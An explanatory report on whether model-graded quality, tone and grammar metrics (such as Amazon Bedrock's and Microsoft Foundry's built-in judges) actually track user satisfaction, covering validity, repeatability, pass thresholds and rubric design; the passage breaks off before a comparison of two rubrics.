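# Do model-graded metrics for response quality, tone and grammar track user satisfaction?

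## What model-graded metrics measure and what makes them valid

A model-graded metric is a score that one language model assigns to text written by another. Companies that run assistants use these metrics to monitor the quality, tone and grammar of far more answers than their staff could read. Establishing whether the scores track user satisfaction requires separate evidence.

A customer might ask an online shop's assistant whether her order will arrive before Friday. The assistant replies, in clean and friendly English, that standard delivery takes three to five working days and that she can follow her parcel on the tracking page. She presses thumbs-down. That night a second model grades the answer 5 out of 5 for grammar, 4 for tone and 4 for helpfulness. The shop's pass threshold is 4, so the answer passes on all three.

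The second model is the judge model. It grades answers using a rubric, the written criteria and scale that define, for example, what earns a 4 for tone. If the shop instead turns on a tone score supplied by its software platform, with the rubric, scale and scoring rule already fixed, it is using a built-in metric. To check the judge, the shop could hire a human rater, a person who grades answers to other people's questions, perhaps with the same rubric. Or it could look at what the user thought, meaning the customer who asked the question and received the answer.

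The judge's scores may all be correct. The grammar was good, so the 5 for grammar is probably right. The customer may have wanted a date rather than a range, or she may dislike the shop's delivery times. The shop would be wrong to read three passing marks as a sign that she was satisfied.

### Why teams grade with models

Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, designed for translation and summarization, score an output by its word overlap with a reference text that a person wrote in advance. They suit the shop poorly because nobody has written a reference answer to each customer's question, and two replies can mean the same thing without sharing a word, as "It'll be with you Thursday" and "Your parcel is due the day before Friday" do. Even on summaries, where references exist, they match human ratings only weakly. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) compared several metrics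 with the human ratings in SummEval, a collection of graded news summaries. Three versions of ROUGE had average rank correlations of 0.17 to 0.21 with those ratings, on a scale where 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relation.

Human raters do better, but *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) calls human evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly". Asking users is free, but they rarely answer. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) followed 372 developers who used an internal coding assistant at Google for nine weeks, and only about 200 of roughly 36,000 conversation turns (0.6%) received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports 65 explicit dislikes across 40,000 sessions in logs from a large Chinese assistant. A judge model, by contrast, can grade every answer overnight.

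In 2023, Zheng's team called the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" and tested it against two collections of human verdicts that they had built. The first, MT-Bench, has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from writing to mathematics. Six chat models answered the questions, and then GPT-4 and 58 human experts, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 85% of first-turn votes, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%. Including ties, the figures fell to 66% and 63%. In the second, Chatbot Arena, members of the public asked two anonymous models a question of their own and voted for the reply they preferred. GPT-4 matched 87% of those votes excluding ties and 64% including them.

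G-Eval, a method developed by Liu and colleagues at Microsoft, scores one text at a time. The judge model receives a description of the task and a written criterion, such as coherence from 1 to 5. It writes its own evaluation steps and then gives a score, which G-Eval refines using the probabilities of the possible scores. Built-in metrics for tone or grammar combine much the same components. With GPT-4 as judge, G-Eval's average correlation with SummEval's human ratings was 0.514, against 0.474 for the best earlier metric in the comparison. However, G-Eval scored summaries by GPT-3.5 higher than summaries by human writers, even where human readers had preferred the human-written ones.

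### Reliability and validity

Both papers evaluated the judge model by its agreement with people. Whether that is enough depends on what one wants from a measurement, a question social scientists have long studied. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought that work to computing. It starts from the difference between a construct, which nobody can observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness, and its operationalization, the procedure that turns observable things into a number for it. Helpfulness is a construct, and the rubric, judge model and five-point scale together are one operationalization of it. A dashboard column headed "helpfulness" makes it easy to confuse the two.

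Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when repeated. If the judge gives the same delivery answer 4 for tone on Monday and 2 on Tuesday, the tone score is unreliable. Jacobs and Wallach cite a worse case, in which a statistical model scored an experienced New York teacher at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next.

Validity is the degree to which a score supports how people interpret and use it. It depends on the use as much as on the score itself. For example, the shop's 5 for grammar may be excellent evidence about grammar but almost no evidence about satisfaction.

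A judge that gave every answer a 4 would be perfectly reliable but useless. Real judges can also miss differences that matter. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) showed this with seven judge models that had to decide whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. The researchers made small edits to the claims, some altering only style or layout and others changing the correct verdict, with human annotators rather than a model deciding the direction of the change. At a setting where the judges held steady through 94.5% of the harmless edits, they responded to only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. These percentages will not carry over to customer service, but the same test could be used there by making the delivery answer worse in the one respect that matters and checking whether the score changes.

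### Four kinds of validity

Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of validity, of which four do most of the work for judge scores.

A metric has content validity to the extent that it covers everything it is meant to measure and nothing else. If a helpfulness rubric covers politeness and completeness but not whether the delivery estimate is right, a judge can follow it faithfully and still measure the wrong thing. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) describes a team of AI agents planning a trip, one of which had the wrong destination. The judge was instructed to flag any statement that contradicted the facts, so it also flagged agents that correctly reported their teammate's mistake. When the agents could read all of one another's messages, the measured hallucination rate rose from 0.289 to 0.554. The increase disappeared when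 Rodrigues counted only the falsehoods that agents asserted as their own. Other judge models supplied those new labels, and human checks are still pending.

Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same construct whose validity is already established. The shop would have some evidence of it if the judge and a carefully trained human rater ranked a hundred answers similarly for tone. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with a poorly validated measure gives a false sense of security. Their example is the scores that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. If two such scores both treat arrests as a stand-in for crimes, they will tend to agree, and the agreement hides their shared flaw.

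Discriminant validity concerns whether a score also picks up a construct it was not meant to measure. If the shop added two spelling mistakes to a reply without changing its warmth and the tone score fell from 4 to 2, the tone metric would be partly measuring grammar. Some overlap between scores is legitimate, but only as much as the constructs themselves are related.

Predictive validity is how well a score predicts a relevant outcome that isn't used to calculate it. If the shop's helpfulness score has predictive validity, answers scoring 4 or 5 should get fewer thumbs-down than answers scoring 2. A company relies on this kind of validity, usually without saying so, when it treats a rising quality score as evidence that its customers are more satisfied. The other three kinds of validity don't guarantee it. Even a flawless grammar metric would predict satisfaction poorly if nearly every answer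 were grammatical, or if customers cared mainly about their parcels.

### The argument of "Neither Valid nor Reliable?"

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) applied this framework to judge models in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*. They mainly argue that researchers and companies adopted judge models faster than anyone checked whether the scores were reliable and valid. They examine four assumptions behind the enthusiasm for these models: that they can stand in for human judgment, that they are capable evaluators, that they scale, and that they are cheap.

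Their most damaging argument is against the assumption about human judgment. Early studies validated judge models mainly by correlating their scores with human ratings from existing benchmarks, a test of convergent validity. This works only if the human ratings are sound, and Chehbouni and colleagues cite a review of twenty years of human evaluation that found vague instructions and criteria that were defined inconsistently or not at all. Tests of judge models against SummEval's fluency ratings show the same problem with definitions. The original annotators looked at five summaries together and rated, from 1 to 5, whether the individual sentences were well written and grammatical. Of three later papers that tested judge models on fluency, one kept that definition but labelled the bottom of the scale "disfluency", a term for a disorder of speech. Another wrote its own definition and used a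 three-point scale, and the third gave the judge no definition. Correlating these scores with the original ratings therefore partly compares answers to different questions.

They cite evidence that judge models score by a different definition of a criterion from the one in the prompt, and that they conflate separate criteria, such as fluency and relevance, which is a failure of discriminant validity. They add that judges' explanations for their scores sound plausible, but studies have not tested whether those explanations reflect how the scores were produced. They also worry that using judge models at scale can be circular, because when related models write the training data and grade the result, scores can rise for reasons unrelated to the task. On cost, they draw a comparison with Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, which researchers also welcomed as cheap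 and scalable before the quality of its data declined.

This position paper draws on a selective reading of much-cited work and contains no new experiment, so it cannot show that any particular tone or grammar metric is invalid. Some of its evidence on capability comes from models that newer ones have since replaced. Its point about human ratings still applies to newer models, because if the ratings are a poor standard, a stronger judge that agrees with them more closely is no more valid. The paper recommends evaluation practices that fit the task and purpose, rather than abandoning judge models.

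### From judge to rater, and from rater to user

A company that infers satisfaction from judge scores usually assumes both that the judge's score matches the grade a human rater would give under the same rubric (the judge-to-rater link) and that the rater's grade matches what the user thought of the answer (the rater-to-user link). Suppose a rater reads the delivery exchange and also gives it 4 for helpfulness. The judge and rater agree perfectly, but neither grade accounts for the fact that the parcel is a birthday present for Friday, or that the customer had already opened the tracking page and found it blank.

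A strong correlation between judge and rater does not make up for a weak one between rater and user, or the reverse. If judge and rater correlate at *a*, and rater and user at *b*, the correlation between judge and user can lie anywhere between *ab* − √((1−*a*²)(1−*b*²)) and *ab* + √((1−*a*²)(1−*b*²)). With *a* = 0.8, which would be a very good result for a judge, and *b* = 0.5, the range runs from −0.12 to 0.92. If judge and user have nothing in common except what the rater also picks up, the correlation is the product, 0.40. When *a* and *b* are both positive, they guarantee that the judge's scores rise with satisfaction only if *a*² + *b*² is greater than 1.

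Most published validation tests only the judge-to-rater link. SummEval's annotators graded summaries they had not asked for, and MT-Bench's experts voted on answers to questions the researchers had written. Surface features alone can also produce some of this agreement. Chen and colleagues found that simple predictors using only the surface form of the answers reproduced 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes, compared with about half for guessing. Chatbot Arena is the notable early exception. Its voters had asked the questions themselves, so GPT-4's agreement with them is evidence about users. But those users chose between two answers, while the shop's customer saw only one, and a person can prefer one reply to another while disliking both.

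There is much less evidence on the rater-to-user link. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026) calls it largely untested whether an outsider can infer a user's perceptions from a transcript. In the study, 124 crowd workers read 200 conversations in which one person recommended films to another, and rated them on 18 qualities from the point of view of the person seeking a film. After adjusting for strict and lenient raters, the reliability of a single rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.30 for satisfaction and 0.12 for how human the recommender seemed. Averaging about five raters raised these to 0.69 and 0.41. Ratings of many supposedly separate qualities also rose and fell together, which psychologists call a halo effect: a rater's overall impression influences every individual rating. So human raters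 have trouble with discriminant validity too, and a shop that checks its judge against one rater's tone grades may be checking it against that rater's general opinion of the answer. The study covered only conversations between humans about films. It also measured whether raters agreed with one another, not with the film-seekers, so even full agreement would not have shown that the raters were right about the user.

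Hong and colleagues compared the verdicts of 26 models directly with users' feedback, rather than with a rater's judgement, on 2,000 exchanges split evenly between good and bad feedback. The best model without special training predicted the feedback correctly 75.3% of the time, against 50% for guessing. It recognised 89.1% of the good exchanges but only 61.5% of the bad, and every other model also leaned towards favourable verdicts.

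## How a rubric becomes a score

The built-in metrics on Amazon's and Microsoft's platforms work in much the same way. The platform inserts a question and an answer into a fixed prompt, the judge model returns a label or a number, and ordinary software converts it, compares it with a threshold or averages it with others. People chose everything except the grade itself, and their choices, such as the wording of the rubric's levels or the pass threshold, can change a result as much as the answer's quality does.

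### One answer through Bedrock's relevance metric

Amazon Bedrock, a service from Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), gives companies access to language models from several developers. Its evaluation tool has eleven built-in metrics, including correctness and refusal, according to AWS's *Use metrics to understand model performance*. AWS also publishes the judge prompts. Its documentation page *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5*, named after one of the available judge models, includes a relevance prompt short enough to follow from start to finish.

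The shop would first choose a judge. AWS's *Evaluate model performance using another LLM as a judge* lists about twenty, from Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The shop can then upload replies its assistant has already sent, and Bedrock grades them directly.

For each reply, Bedrock fills the prompt's two blanks with the customer's question about her order and the assistant's answer. The judge receives neither the order record nor any information about what the customer did next. AWS tells the judge to assess "how focused the LLM response is on the given question" and to choose one of five levels.

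| Label | What it covers | Value | Value ÷ 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| not at all | no part of the reply is relevant | 0 | 0.00 |
| slightly | nearly all of the reply is irrelevant, or the relevant part is not a direct answer | 1 | 0.25 |
| somewhat | about half of the reply is relevant | 2 | 0.50 |
| mostly | nearly all of the reply is relevant | 3 | 0.75 |
| completely | every part of the reply is relevant | 4 | 1.00 |

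The judge must respond in JSON, a structured text format that software can read. It writes a justification first, then one of the five labels. Because a language model writes text in order, the label can depend on the justification. AWS's mapping then converts the label to a number.

Everything in the delivery reply concerns delivery, so "completely" fits. But the customer asked whether her parcel would come before Friday, and the reply doesn't tell her. "Slightly" therefore fits too, because its definition includes relevant information that is not a direct answer. The five levels mostly measure how much of the text is on topic, but "slightly" also depends on directness. AWS gives no rule for a reply that is entirely on topic but indirect, so two careful judges could score this one 4 and 1.

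Bedrock then normalises the value to a range of 0 to 1, according to AWS's *New RAG evaluation and LLM-as-a-judge capabilities in Amazon Bedrock*. AWS's documentation of the metric doesn't give the formula, but it is probably the label's value divided by the highest possible value, as in the last column of the table. A sample report in AWS's *LLM-as-a-judge on Amazon Bedrock Model Evaluation* is consistent with this. Its helpfulness score is 0.83, and the second-highest of the seven helpfulness labels is worth 5 out of 6, which is also 0.83. An average over several answers could produce the same score, so the formula remains an inference. If it is right, the delivery reply scores either 1.00 or 0.25.

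Finally, Bedrock averages the scores over the whole dataset. This treats the labels as evenly spaced, so moving from "slightly" to "somewhat" counts as much as moving from "mostly" to "completely". The average also doesn't show how the scores are spread. Ten replies graded "mostly" average 0.75, and so does a set of five graded "completely" and five graded "somewhat", but in the second case half the customers received replies that were about half irrelevant. The histogram in Bedrock's console would show the difference.

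Sharing a 0-to-1 range does not make averages from different metrics comparable. Bedrock's metrics have between two and seven levels, and the helpfulness scale has seven points but only six in AWS's version for systems that retrieve documents before answering. For harmfulness, lower scores are better. The instruction-following metric gives no score when the question contains no explicit instruction, so its average may cover only a fraction of the answers.

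### Pass thresholds and finer scores

Microsoft Foundry, a competing platform, mostly uses scales from 1 to 5 and marks each score as a pass or fail. *Evaluating AI Agents* (kaiqi, 2026), a post on Microsoft's Foundry blog, includes a sample result with a pass threshold of 3. This is the middle level, so it converts to 0.5 on Bedrock's scale, using (score − 1) ÷ 4. A company that moved from Foundry to Bedrock and divided 3 by 5 instead would set its threshold at 0.6 and accidentally make its test stricter, since "somewhat" would no longer pass.

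A threshold in the middle of the scale is also generous. On Bedrock's relevance scale, it would pass a reply that is about half irrelevant. Someone who reads on a dashboard that 95% of replies passed therefore learns little unless they also know the threshold and what that level means.

The single label itself discards information. In developing G-Eval, Liu and colleagues found that judges usually returned whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, and that on some tasks one number, such as 3, dominated. Many answers of different quality therefore tied. Their solution uses the fact that a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) before it writes one. G-Eval takes the probability of each score and calculates the weighted sum:

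score = Σ p(s) × s, or on a five-point scale, p(1) × 1 + p(2) × 2 + … + p(5) × 5

Suppose a judge gives one reply a 40% probability of a 3 and a 60% probability of a 4, and another reply 10% and 90%. If the judge returns the most likely score, both replies get a 4. Averaging the scores, weighted by their probabilities, breaks the tie, giving the first reply 3.6 and the second 3.9.

GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so Liu's team asked it for each score 20 times, with the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) at 1, and used the frequencies in place of probabilities. On SummEval's summaries, weighting raised the average rank correlation with human ratings from 0.346 to 0.401 for GPT-3.5, but by only 0.012 for GPT-4. On Kendall's tau, another rank statistic, GPT-4 did better without weighting, which Liu and colleagues attribute to how tau handles ties.

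The method is still in use. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) applies it to scores from 0 to 100, so a judge that puts 60% probability on 30 and 40% on 40 gives a score of 34. The method suits prompts like G-Eval's, which ask only for the score. With a prompt like Bedrock's, the judge argues for one label before choosing, so it will probably put nearly all the probability on that label. Measuring the judge's uncertainty would then require running the whole prompt several times.

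### The Microsoft Foundry study

In the post's study, Microsoft's team ran its own metrics repeatedly and compared them with human experts. The team generated 600 synthetic conversations (3,378 turns) about weather, distances and other location questions. The assistant ran on GPT-4o-mini and could call ten functions of Azure Maps, Microsoft's mapping service. The team varied the assistant's instructions to make excellent, average and bad versions, then paired each with two kinds of simulated user, one clear and one vague, in six scripted scenarios. The resulting wide range of quality should make grading easier than it would be on a real assistant's mostly competent replies.

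The study covered four metrics, which Microsoft calls evaluators. Relevance measures whether the final response was useful and on topic. Intent Resolution measures whether the assistant identified and fulfilled what the user wanted. Task Adherence measures whether it followed instructions, and Tool Call Accuracy measures whether it used the mapping functions correctly. Five OpenAI models served as judges, all at temperature 0, which is supposed to make a model choose the most likely token every time. Seven human experts graded with the same rubrics.

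The team then ran Intent Resolution 100 times on the same input with each judge. None of the 500 runs gave a score of 1 or 2. The first three columns of figures are Microsoft's counts, and the last two are calculated from them.

| Judge model | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 | Mean | Passes at threshold 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 40 | 60 | 0 | 3.60 | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4 | 34 | 62 | 4.58 | 96% |
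| GPT-4.1-nano | 48 | 52 | 0 | 3.52 | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 69 | 17 | 4.03 | 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 90 | 10 | 4.10 | 100% |

GPT-4.1 gave a 3 forty times and a 4 sixty times, for a mean of 3.6. At a threshold of 3, every run passes, so a team looking only at pass rates would think the metric was perfectly stable. At a threshold of 4, 60% of runs pass, and two runs picked at random give different verdicts about 48% of the time. The result at that threshold also depends on how the runs are combined, because the mean of 3.6 fails but a majority vote passes.

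The judges also differ. GPT-4.1-mini most often gave a 5, a score that GPT-4.1 never gave. If the shop switched between them to save money, its scores could jump by a full point on some replies without any change in its assistant.

This was a single input, and its scores were probably unusually unstable. GPT-4.1's scores in the table have a variance of 0.24, while the post reports an average within-judge variance of 0.091 for this version of the evaluator. If both figures use the same five-point scale, scores for most inputs varied considerably less.

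The human experts agreed with one another on 60–70% of scores on the five-point scale and 89–93% of pass-or-fail verdicts. For Relevance and Tool Call Accuracy, kaiqi reports that the leading judge models agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another, but gives no figures for this.

Intent Resolution did worse, but the post is unclear about how much worse. In a passage about how well models match human judgment, the text compares two figures, 58.7% on the five-point scale and 75.6% on pass or fail, with the agreement between humans. The table lists the same two figures as agreement *between judge models*, and puts agreement with the human experts at 66.0% on pass or fail. Quoting 75.6% as the metric's accuracy therefore probably overstates it by almost ten points.

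Microsoft also tested a second version of the Intent Resolution rubric:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with experts, pass/fail | 66.0% | 75.7% |
| Precision | 61.6% | 90.5% |
| Recall | 83.3% | 62.2% |
| Agreement between judges, five-point scale | 58.7% | 69.9% |
| Agreement between judges, pass/fail | 75.6% | 88.9% |
| Variance within a judge | 0.091 | 0.061 |

Precision here is presumably the share of answers the judge passed that the experts also passed, and recall is the share of answers the experts passed that the judge also passed. On that reading, version 1 was lenient, since the experts would have failed 38 of every 100 answers it passed. Version 2 reduced that to about 10, but it also failed 38% of the answers the experts considered good, up from 17%.

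The post calls version 2 an improvement, and it is one for a company that mainly wants to catch bad answers. But if the experts passed half of the answers, which roughly fits the reported figures, the judge's pass rate would fall from 68% to 34% on the same conversations. A company that treated the pass rate as a measure of user satisfaction would conclude that satisfaction had halved, even though the assistant had not changed.

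Another of the post's lessons is that a judge needs the context of the conversation. If a user asks about the weather in Paris and then asks whether it will be sunny "there", a judge that is given only the second question may mark a reply about Paris as irrelevant. Microsoft's evaluators received the full conversation history. Bedrock's relevance prompt has no separate place for this history, so a customer would have to include earlier messages with the question.

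The study tests how well model judges' scores agree with human raters' scores, and it includes no real users. The conversations were invented, and the judges all came from one developer, whose models in the study have since been overtaken by newer ones. Microsoft lists Intent Resolution as a preview feature and does not recommend preview features for production workloads.

### Repeatability in newer judge models

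Some newer judges give steadier scores, but none of those tested below was perfectly consistent. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) had seven models grade the same student-style projects three times each, in percentages. A model's three scores differed by almost 4 points on average and were identical for only 12% of submissions. The difference was smallest for GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, at about 2 points, and largest for GLM-5.3 Flash, at 5. Gemini 3.8 Flash's scores tended to match because they were at the maximum, so a judge can become consistent by no longer distinguishing between answers.

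*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) tested judges on a different task, finding the step where an AI agent went wrong. GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer in all three passes on 18 of 20 cases, GPT-6.1 Sol on 15, GPT-5.5 on 10 and the older o3 on 5. Newer models were not always more consistent, since GPT-6 Luna also gave the same answer on only 10.

Ayyagari (2026) reports the largest differences between judges in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, which ran four judges ten times each at temperature 0 on one cloud platform. When the judges compared pairs of answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 contradicted itself between two runs in as few as 0.13% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in as many as 9.7%. Because the rates differed this much even on the same platform, a company cannot apply a single published error rate for "LLM judges" to its own judge.

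Average scores vary much less than individual grades when the grading is repeated. *ReFigBench* (2026) had GPT-5.4 grade 10,000 reconstructed scientific figures three times. A typical item's score had a standard deviation of 3.0 to 3.8 points across the runs, yet one system's average was 77.4, 77.3 and 77.5. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, found the same pattern when GPT-4.1 repeatedly compared two models' answers to 500 prompts. The overall score moved by about one point out of 100 between runs, while the outcome changed on 21.2% of prompts. Between the first two runs, 56 outcomes moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so the changes mostly cancelled out.

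The shop's monthly average may therefore be repeatable even when the grade on a particular customer's reply is not. If the grades on 1,000 replies were each as unstable as the one in Microsoft's GPT-4.1 example, rerunning the judge would typically move their average by only about 0.015 points on the five-point scale. It would still be unwise to use grades from a single run to pick out individual replies for review or to compare them with individual thumbs-down ratings.

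It is not fully settled why temperature 0 fails to give identical results. Ayyagari proposes possible causes but does not test them. One is tiny rounding differences that arise when a cloud provider processes many customers' requests together. These differences change the output only when two tokens are almost equally likely. If the judge writes its reasoning before its label, one different word near the start can lead to a different argument and a different label.

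Yorke's results fit this explanation. GPT-4.1 changed 17.7% to 21.2% of its outcomes on a rerun when it reasoned first, and only 2.0% to 7.0% when it gave the verdict alone. But the basic version without reasoning also called a tie on 43.5% of prompts, compared with 18.5% for the standard version, so some of its extra consistency may have come from declining to choose. Verdicts changed most often on close calls, with 43.4% of ties changing on a rerun, compared with about 5% of the clearest preferences.

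Changing the judge can change a score more than rerunning the same judge does. In *ComplexIF* (2026), three judges graded the same saved answers from 14 models. As judges, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 68.1% on average and GPT-5.5 passed 61.2%. That 6.9-point gap is almost four times the 1.8 points between two of the tested models, successive versions of Claude Sonnet. Ayyagari's four judges rated answers to MT-Bench's questions from 1 to 10, and their average ratings ranged from 7.64 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 9.58 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

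Judges agree more on how systems rank than on what scores they should get. In *RubricAtlas* (2026), a second judge scored research reports 8 points lower than the first, but it did not reverse the order of any two systems that the first had scored more than two points apart. A company choosing between two assistants can therefore often use a strict or lenient judge, but if it has promised to keep 90% of replies above a threshold, the choice of judge may determine whether it meets that target.

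The wording around the rubric can have a similar effect. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) found that restructuring the judge's prompt changed the results by more than 5 percentage points for one combination of judge and graded model. Changing the temperature of another judge changed its results by at most 0.6 points. The effect of the prompt was smaller or in the opposite direction for other combinations, so there is no standard correction.

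### Reducing the noise

The simplest remedy is to grade each answer several times and average the grades. If a single grade has standard deviation σ and the runs are independent, the average of *n* grades has standard deviation σ/√*n*. GPT-4.1's grades in Microsoft's example have a standard deviation of 0.49, so averaging four runs reduces it to about 0.24, and averaging 25 reduces it to about 0.10.

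Pass or fail decisions close to a threshold improve more slowly with repeated runs. If a reply has a 60% chance of passing on each run, a majority vote over five runs passes it 68% of the time, and a vote over 25 runs passes it 85% of the time.

Most replies don't need many repeated gradings. *CARE* (2026), which checks medical summaries, has GPT-5-mini grade every sentence five times, and between 63% and 90% of sentences received the same grade each time, depending on the dataset and the criterion. In *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) grade every answer a few times, then use the remaining calls on the answers whose average scores are least certain. Their method achieved the same worst-case error as the closest practical alternatives with almost half the calls. But repetition only brings the score closer to that judge's own long-run average, so if the judge misreads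 "slightly" as a comment on length, more runs won't correct the error.

Lowering the judge's temperature makes its scores more consistent with less compute. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), the average standard deviation of a judge's repeated scores fell from 1.01 at temperature 1 to 0.07 at temperature 0. The judge's average scores ranked the answers about equally well at both settings, so the main gain was more stable individual scores.

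A pass/fail scale also makes grades look more consistent. Microsoft's experts agreed far more often on pass or fail than on five levels, and the judges in *GrowLoop* (2026) matched expert labels 95–96% of the time on whether a response had a fatal safety problem, against 82–86% on graded quality. The safety question may just be easier, though. Part of any gain also comes from merging levels, since two raters who give a 4 and a 5 disagree on the five-point scale but agree once both count as a pass. Chance agreement rises too, so researchers use statistics that correct for it, such as Cohen's kappa. A pass/fail score also doesn't distinguish an adequate reply from an excellent one, and users may well notice that difference.

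Using a panel of several judges reduces the effect of any one judge's strictness or leniency, but the result still depends on which judges are included. The five judges in Microsoft's example have a combined mean of 3.97, just below the threshold of 4. Without GPT-4.1-nano, the mean is 4.08 and the reply passes. Models from the same family also provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models. In *Executable Prefix Values*, the two GPT-6 judges agreed with each other far more often than either did with GPT-5.5 or o3. All the judges on a panel normally read the same rubric and transcript, so a flaw in the rubric or missing information about the customer's situation affects them all.

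More specific criteria can bring judges' scores closer together. In *RubricEval* (2026), three judges gave one model's answers scores ranging from 55% to 80%. When the judges reasoned about each criterion separately instead of the whole checklist at once, the range narrowed to 62–74%. A 12-point gap would still be enough to change many decisions.

Fixing the version of the judge model also keeps the scale from changing unnoticed. Ayyagari's averages for the same MT-Bench answers were 8.33 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 7.64 with Sonnet 4.6. A company that let its judge upgrade automatically would have seen scores drop by about 0.7 points with no change in the answers. AWS recommends using the same judge for all comparisons, but it also updates the selection of judges and their prompts, so a customer should record both. A platform can also withdraw a fixed version, as happened during Ayyagari's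 study with an older Gemini model that was meant to be part of the comparison. A company can prepare by keeping a sample of old answers and having the new judge grade them before it takes over.

None of these measures can make a judge valid. Microsoft's team found that its more consistent evaluators also agreed better with human experts, and suggests that companies could need only a small set of human labels. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) gives a reason not to rely on that pattern. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave 60 physics essays marks out of 20, six times each at temperature 0. Only about 10% of the marks were identical across runs, but the model ranked the essays similarly each time, with a rank correlation of about 0.85 between runs. Its correlation with the human ranking was only about 0.1. Averaging away all of the judge's remaining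 inconsistency would raise that to about 0.11, according to the standard formula for measurement noise.

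## Grammar and fluency metrics

Microsoft and Amazon each provide a built-in metric for how well an answer is written, but their rubrics define good writing in nearly opposite ways. Long sentences and advanced vocabulary raise Microsoft's fluency score and lower Amazon's readability score. Neither metric measures grammar alone. Most English-language assistants rarely make grammar mistakes, so a grammar-only metric would detect few errors in their answers.

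### Microsoft's fluency prompt

Microsoft's open-source file *FluencyEvaluator.cs* contains the whole fluency prompt, which defines fluency as a mixture of grammatical accuracy, vocabulary range, sentence complexity, coherence and overall readability. The judge model receives the assistant's answer but not the question. It writes out its reasoning and a short explanation, then gives a whole-number score from 1 to 5. The prompt defines each score and illustrates it with two sample responses.

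| Score | Level | Grammar | Vocabulary and sentences | Length of the samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emergent | pervasive errors | tiny vocabulary, fragments | 8 and 6 words |
| 2 | Basic | frequent errors | limited vocabulary, short sentences | 9 and 8 words |
| 3 | Competent | occasional errors | adequate vocabulary, sentences may be simple and alike | 11 and 11 words |
| 4 | Proficient | minor errors at most | varied vocabulary, complex sentences | 21 and 19 words |
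| 5 | Exceptional | no errors | sophisticated vocabulary, complex and varied sentences | 30 and 25 words |

Grammar matters a great deal at the bottom of the scale but much less from level 3 upwards. One sample for level 2 is "I like play soccer. I watch movie. It fun." The definition of level 3 allows occasional errors, but neither sample contains one. For example, "I try to eat healthy food and exercise regularly by jogging" is correct. A writer who makes no mistakes can get from 3 to 5 only by using rarer words and more elaborate sentences. One of the samples for level 5 begins "Globalization exerts a profound influence on cultural diversity" and continues for another 22 words. The topics also become weightier, from pizza and soccer to globalization and education, so a judge might partly grade the topic.

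The scale would suit a test of how much English a student has learned, since a student who writes only short sentences may be unable to write long ones. A modern language model can write long sentences, so a short one is not evidence of poor English. The judge also doesn't see the question, so it cannot assess whether the response meets the customer's need. "Yes, on Thursday" may be exactly what a customer wanted, while a polished English reply to a customer who wrote in Spanish would lose no marks.

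Microsoft's documentation page *General purpose evaluators* demonstrates the metric on the answer "No, Marie Curie is born in Warsaw." The verb should be "was". The sample output describes the sentence as "clear and grammatically correct" and gives it a 3 because it lacks complexity and variety. A 3 is defensible, since that level allows occasional errors, but the judge missed the only mistake and penalised the sentence for being simple. The answer passes at the default threshold of 3.

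An answer further down the same page uses the right tense: "According to wikipedia, Marie Curie was not born in Paris but in Warsaw." It also gets a 3, again for lack of complexity. Two sample outputs are too few to test the metric, but both scores follow from how the rubric defines level 3.

Microsoft's more recent documentation says that the fluency metric supports only English and that its scores may be less reliable for answers under about 20 tokens. The Marie Curie sentence is well below that length, as are many good replies to customers. The source code describes the prompt as tuned for GPT-4o as the judge and warns that results can be especially poor with smaller models. The newer documentation recommends GPT-5 mini for its balance of performance and cost, but doesn't report how closely GPT-5 mini's scores match those of human raters.

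### Bedrock's readability prompt

Bedrock has no built-in grammar metric. The closest is readability, for which AWS tells the judge to assess how easily a typical reader could understand the answer at a normal reading speed. The criteria favour answers that use familiar words, little jargon and short sentences with few clauses, have a clear structure and get to the point quickly. The prompt does not mention grammatical errors, so "Marie Curie is born in Warsaw" could receive full marks. The prompt also wrongly gives the typical order of an easy sentence as subject-object-verb, instead of the usual English subject-verb-object, though judge models probably ignore this error.

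The shop's assistant could tell a customer the same thing in a plain sentence or an ornate one:

- **Plain:** "Your parcel left our warehouse this morning and will arrive on Thursday."
- **Ornate:** "Having departed our fulfilment facility this morning, your consignment is anticipated to reach its designated destination on Thursday, notwithstanding the customary vicissitudes of regional distribution."

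The scores below come from applying the two rubrics by hand, and a judge model's scores might differ by one level. The figures in brackets are the same scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

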